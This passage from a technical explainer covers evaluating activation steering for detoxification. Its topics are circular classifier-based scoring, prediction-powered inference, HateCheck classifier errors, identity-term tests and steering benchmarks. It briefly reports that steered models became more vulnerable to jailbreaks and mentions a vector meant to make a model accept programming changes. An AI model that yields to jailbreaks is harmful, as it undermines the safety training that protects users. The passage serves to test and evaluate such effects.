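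With 300 ratings and a very large number of scored texts, the standard error in this example is 1.4 points. Matching that with human ratings alone would take about 470 texts. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies both flagged rates by a weight, which the evaluator chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the classifier is useless, the best weight is zero, which leaves just the human average.

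The method suits circular evaluation because it remains valid when the same classifier labeled the steering data and guided the choice of layer. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the classifier is biased. If steered text scored well because of the classifier's errors, the human ratings of that text will reveal them, but the estimate will be less precise.

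This guarantee depends on rating a random sample of the steered model's own output. Researchers need separate ratings for each steering strength they compare and for the unsteered model. If they use the ratings to choose a strength, they should rate a new sample for the final result, because the original ratings will overstate how well the chosen strength works.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier ratings determine which models people compare next. For a single toxicity rate, though, sampling from simple score bands may be enough. When Liu and colleagues had already sampled from ten bands, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling by band and the correction use the same information, so an evaluator who has sampled by score can report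 the weighted human average with little loss of accuracy.

### When raters disagree or share the classifier's bias

All these calculations assume that the human ratings are correct. If raters tend to consider African-American English rude, prediction-powered inference will reproduce that bias, with a narrow confidence interval that makes the estimate look reliable. Having raters use the classifier's definition of toxicity, as Welbl and colleagues largely did, increases this risk.

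Welbl and colleagues also chose not to tell raters about dialect. They reasoned that a language model has no identity of its own, so it isn't safe for it to use reclaimed slurs as members of a group might. They acknowledge that this would be wrong for some applications. A plausible example is a model that helps people write in their own voice, where the same text could count as a success or a failure depending on the raters' instructions.

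Much disagreement about toxicity is of this kind. Welbl and colleagues list cases that their instructions left open, including neutral reports of war and crime, quotations of toxic text, satire, discriminatory political opinions, rudeness toward Nazis, and sexual health advice. The evaluator should decide such cases in advance and write the decisions into the instructions. The rule for doubtful texts also affects the result. Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer "toxic" when in doubt, while Welbl and colleagues told them to choose "I'm not sure" and then discarded those answers, so the two studies' toxicity rates aren't comparable.

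Rating toxic text can also harm the people who do it. Welbl and colleagues repeatedly asked their raters how the work affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without toxic language. Based on each rater's most negative answer, 30% said it affected them much more negatively and 32% said a bit more negatively. Raters could leave the task or alternate it with other work, and some left.

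The researchers also capped texts with a Perspective score above 0.5 at 30% of the sample, which limits how far an evaluator can oversample them. Score bands and prediction-powered inference also reduce raters' exposure to abuse, because they require fewer ratings to reach the same precision.

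## Testing for the labeler's known errors

An evaluator who knows a labeler's mistakes can test directly whether steering exploits them. The most useful tests are counting identity terms before and after steering, and asking questions that a model can't answer well without naming a group, because neither needs a toxicity classifier. Comparing the steering vector with a random one is easier, but it can't detect labeling errors.

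### Finding out which errors to test for

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech classifiers. The cases cover 18 kinds of hateful text, 11 kinds of harmless text, and seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each harmless case differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

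An evaluator can run both the labeler and the scorer on these cases. Steering can exploit any kind of text that both get wrong. The table shows how often two classifiers wrongly flagged harmless cases. The Perspective figures are from 2020. The Llama-3 figures are from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) and are averages over several definitions of hate speech.

| Harmless text | Example | Perspective | Llama-3 |
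|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two Muslims." | 16% | 8% |
| Positive mention | "I love Muslims." | 46% | 15% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 96% | 37% |
| Objection that quotes hate | "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 84% | 94% |
| Objection that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting." | 82% | 80% |
| Reclaimed slur | A group member's friendly use of a slur | 72% | 71% |

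Llama-3 did better on simple mentions of a group but was no better at recognizing objections to hate. A steering vector computed from Llama-3's labels could make a model less likely to object to hate, and a scorer with the same error would rate that as an improvement.

The test needs hateful cases too. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier that Röttger and colleagues tested, never flagged a neutral or positive mention of a group, but it caught only 8% of explicit statements of hatred such as "I hate Muslims".

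More recent language models make different mistakes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four of them on the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, so that only the identity term varied. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) above 95% on HateCheck as a whole. When the sentences were otherwise identical, false positive rates largely stopped differing between groups. But Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanation described the sentence as personal dislike or as not targeting a group, but cited group membership when the same sentence was about another group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech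 that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

If such a model labels the steering data, an evaluator should check both whether misogyny remains after steering and whether harmless mentions disappear. A second language model may not help, because all four models failed on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

HateCheck has several successors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers low-resource languages of Southeast Asia. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,838 texts that six language models generated about 34 identity groups, and had three people label them. This set is closer to steered output than HateCheck, whose handwritten cases average nine words. The classifiers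 tested in *HateBench* did worse on text from newer versions of the language models.

### Counting words before and after steering

The simplest test is to run the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, with the same number of continuations and the same length limit, and count what changed. The main things to measure are identity terms and refusals for detoxification, and refusals, negations, hedges and answer length for truthfulness. Shorter texts have room for fewer identity terms, so the evaluator should count these terms per 1,000 words as well as per text.

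Individual terms are rare. In Welbl and colleagues' study, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations. Detecting a drop to half that rate would take about 6,700 continuations from each model, more than twice the 3,000 that Makarov generated. For a list of terms that together appear in 5% of texts, detecting a drop by half would take only about 900 from each model.

A drop in the number of texts with identity terms isn't always a fault, because removing abuse of gay people also removes the word "gay". People should therefore sort the texts that contain identity terms into abusive and harmless. Suppose 100 unsteered texts mention a group and 40 of them are abusive, while 45 steered texts mention it and 5 of them are abusive. Abusive mentions have fallen by 88%, but harmless mentions have also fallen by a third, from 60 to 40.

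Counting words misses anything that lacks a clear vocabulary. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* about an earlier study that measured steering toward weddings by counting words such as "bride", a method that works for a topic but not for an abstract behavior. Word counts would also miss most of a change in dialect. A model that mentions Muslims as often as before, but only in connection with terrorism, would pass a test that counts mentions.

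### Swapping identity terms

To find out whether steering treats groups differently, the evaluator can give the model prompts that are identical except for the identity term. Wang and Song compare each group's error rate with the average for the other six groups on the same template. The same calculation works for any change that steering causes:

excess change for a group = its change − average change for the other groups.

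For example, suppose a model refuses to continue 2% of prompts about each group before steering. After steering, it refuses 12% of prompts about gay people and an average of 3% of prompts about the other groups. The excess is (12 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 9 percentage points. Subtracting the unsteered rates accounts for any difference in how the model already treated the groups.

This comparison misses harm that affects every group equally. If steering makes a model avoid all seven groups to the same degree, every excess is zero. Each template should therefore also have a version that names no protected group, such as "I live with two teachers."

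HateCheck's neutral sentences are easy to turn into such prompts. Another common source is *BOLD* (Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for measuring bias in open-ended text. It contains sentence openings from English Wikipedia about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology, such as "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the". Welbl and colleagues used BOLD's sentences about actors and ethnic groups in their coverage test. The openings are more natural than templates, but those for different groups are about different people and subjects, so they differ in more than the group named. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, also warns that BOLD may inherit Wikipedia's biases.

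Results on BOLD depend on output length and the choice of scorer. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) reports that GPT-2's continuations of prompts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as those about men after 10 tokens, and 1.4 times after 50. Measures of toxicity, sentiment and respect for the group led to different conclusions about whether the model was biased. If steering shortens the output, it could appear to reduce bias for that reason alone.

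### Questions that need a group named

A model that avoids mentioning a group will do badly on prompts where a good answer has to name it, such as "Which religion observes Ramadan?" or a request for a speech at the wedding of two men. To test for the labeler's error on objections to hate, the evaluator can show the model a hateful remark and ask what is wrong with the remark.

Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% takes about 140 of these prompts per model, while word counts need thousands of texts. The prompts need fewer because the unsteered model names the group almost every time. The set should also include questions of similar difficulty that involve no group, such as "Which planet has the largest rings?" If accuracy falls equally on both kinds of question, steering has probably damaged the model in general.

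This test can't show whether a steered model avoids a subject when given a choice, because the prompt sets the subject. The model may name Islam when a question requires it and still never choose a Muslim character for a story. Word counts on open prompts can detect this avoidance, so the two tests complement each other.

### Why loss on text about a group is not enough

As mentioned earlier, filtering can suppress a topic while barely changing the loss per token. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering. Suppose a model writes a text x with probability p(x), and a filter accepts it with probability c(x), or makes the model start again. The filtered model then produces x with probability

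p(x) c(x) / Z,

where Z is the average chance of acceptance. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, then c(x) is at least ε. Z can't exceed 1, so the new probability is at least ε p(x). Loss per token is −ln p(x) divided by the number of tokens n, so filtering raises it by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

For instance, suppose a filter accepts only a quarter of texts about gay people but accepts all other texts. If 1% of the unfiltered model's texts are about gay people, that share falls to roughly 0.25% for the filtered model. Yet the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most −ln(0.25)/100 = 0.014 per token.

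Even a filter that let through only one in 100 million of these texts would raise the loss by at most 0.18. For comparison, the strictest training-data filtering raised the loss on the least toxic web pages by 0.17.

The proof doesn't cover steering, which changes the prediction of every token and can raise the loss much further. But Welbl and colleagues argue that the same concern applies to PPLM and other methods, and a simple calculation supports them. If steering makes a model ten times less likely to write "gay" at the one point in a 100-token text where the word appears, and changes nothing else, the loss at that word rises by ln(10) = 2.3, but the average loss rises by only 2.3/100 = 0.023.

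An evaluator should also report the loss on the identity term alone. Short texts help because they spread the effect over fewer tokens. A large increase in loss is still good evidence of lost coverage.

### Removing the suspect part of the vector

If the evaluator suspects that part of the gain comes from avoiding groups, they can remove that part of the steering vector and steer again. They first need a direction for mentioning a group, such as the difference of means between harmless texts that mention one and similar texts that don't. With g as that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

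v′ = v − (v · g) g.

In the earlier example, removing the second component of the vector (0.7, 0.4) leaves (0.7, 0), and the score gain falls from 0.65 to 0.49. The evaluator should not rescale the new vector to the old length, because that would steer harder against toxicity and hide part of the fall.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about whether a behavior was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with these answers labeled A, B and C. They computed steering vectors from the questions and then reassigned the letters. A vector that had captured the meaning of "expected" should have pushed the models toward that answer's new letter. On average over four models, the vectors instead pushed more strongly toward the old letter under all five reassignments.

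The researchers then split each vector into a part that directly affected the choice between letters and a remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the push toward the old letter, while the remainder produced 1.0%. Removing the first part didn't make the vectors follow the meaning any better. However, vectors for a different set of moral judgments mostly did follow the meaning.

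For toxicity, removing g can lower the score even when the lost gain was real. Suppose the labels and the scorer are perfect, but the directions for toxicity and for mentioning a group have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Removing g then takes away 0.5², or 25%, of a real gain, which is about the same fall as in the flawed example above. To tell the two cases apart, people can rate the toxicity of text from the original vector and from the one without g. If they find equal toxicity, the original vector's extra score gain was false.

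Removing a direction may also leave related problems in place. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested a steering method that makes models refuse fewer harmless requests. They first removed the direction for refusing harmful requests from the steering vector. The steered models still refused plainly harmful requests but became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. An evaluator who has removed the group direction should therefore repeat the other tests with prompts unlike those used to find that direction.

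### Comparing with a random vector

A random vector of the same length, as in the ITI study, can show whether merely disturbing the model would produce the gain, but it can't reveal an error in the labels. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity with a given direction, such as the one for mentioning a group, is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of five random vectors from their results, but the push toward the old letter remained, and only reassigning the letters exposed it.

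Other control vectors are more informative. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the training examples between the two classes and computes a difference of means as usual. This gives a vector typical of the data but unrelated to the labels. It is usually much shorter than the real steering vector, so the evaluator has to scale it up for a fair comparison.

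Another test is to reverse the steering vector. If both v and −v lower the toxicity score, as happened with the steered protein models, the steering is probably just damaging the output. However, a vector that points away from mentions of gay people would pass this test if the scorer wrongly treats those mentions as toxic, because reversing the vector would raise the score.

### Planting a harmless error

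An evaluator can find out which of these tests work by creating a labeling error on purpose. No published study appears to have planted the same error in both the steering data and the scorer. Anderson and colleagues corrupted only the steering data. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Take texts whose toxicity labels people have checked, and choose a harmless topic that is unrelated to toxicity, such as gardening.
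2. Relabel the harmless gardening texts as toxic, and train a classifier on these labels to act as the scorer.
3. Compute one steering vector from the altered labels and another from the correct ones.
4. Steer with each vector, then compare the results from the altered scorer, an independent classifier, human raters, word counts and perplexity.

The altered scorer should give the altered vector a better score, and a count of gardening words should show why. Perplexity would probably be normal. Human raters should find no extra fall in toxicity, but they may not notice the missing gardening texts unless asked about the topic.

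If gardening texts make up 20% of the toxic class, the simple model gives the vector (0.8, 0.2), and only 6% of the altered scorer's gain comes from avoiding gardening. If they make up 50%, half of the gain does. Planting errors of several sizes would show the smallest error that each test can detect. A test that misses a large planted error isn't worth relying on, but one that detects it could still miss a subtler problem, since gardening is much easier to recognize from a few words than a dialect is.

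### What steering benchmarks check

General standards for evaluating steering don't address circularity directly. In 2024, Pres and colleagues proposed that an evaluation should do four things:

- test open-ended text
- take account of the probabilities the model gives to its words
- allow comparisons between behaviors
- compare the steered model with a baseline

They showed why open-ended tests matter with a vector meant to make a model accept changes to its programming. The model agreed to a change when the prompt listed the answers as options, but not when the question was open-ended. None of the four requirements concerns the source of the labels, so a circular evaluation can meet them all.

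Their method measures separately how steering changes the probability of wanted and unwanted continuations, which would help to expose a false gain. With HateCheck's contrasting sentences, an evaluator could check whether detoxification makes "I hate immigrants" less likely without also making "I love immigrants" less likely.

In later work, Goyal and Daumé look more closely at side effects, asking whether steering preserves general abilities, closely related behavior, and that same behavior under unusual or adversarial prompts. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight checked general abilities, two at least partly checked related behavior, and none checked it under such prompts. For detoxification, an obvious related behavior to check is whether the model can still write harmlessly about groups targeted by abuse.

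*SteeringSafety*, previously called SteeringControl, measures the side effects of steering on 18 datasets covering nine areas, including bias, political views and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user). Steering to reduce hallucinations moved one model's political answers to the left and another's to the right. Reasoning hardly changed, so a test of general ability would have missed most of the side effects.

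The benchmark summarizes changes on datasets outside the steered area as the square root of the average squared change, which can hide a serious problem in one dataset. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 percentage points and the rest don't change, the summary figure is only 10 points. The bias tests also use multiple-choice or agree-or-disagree questions instead of open-ended writing.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on 15 measures. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than their main prompting method without also having more side effects overall. Side effects tended to be worse in languages other than English. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference-of-means method lowered the relevance of answers by 0.27 points on a two-point scale in English, but by an average of 0.61 points in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

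A toxicity vector can also change a text's sentiment. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found that steering summaries by Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model toward toxicity also made them more negative, while steering toward negative sentiment hardly affected toxicity. Steering away from toxicity might therefore make text more positive, and a classifier that mistakes negative text for toxic text would count that change as a drop in toxicity. The evaluator can test for this by having the steered and unsteered models summarize the same sad news stories and checking whether the steered summaries leave out the bad news.
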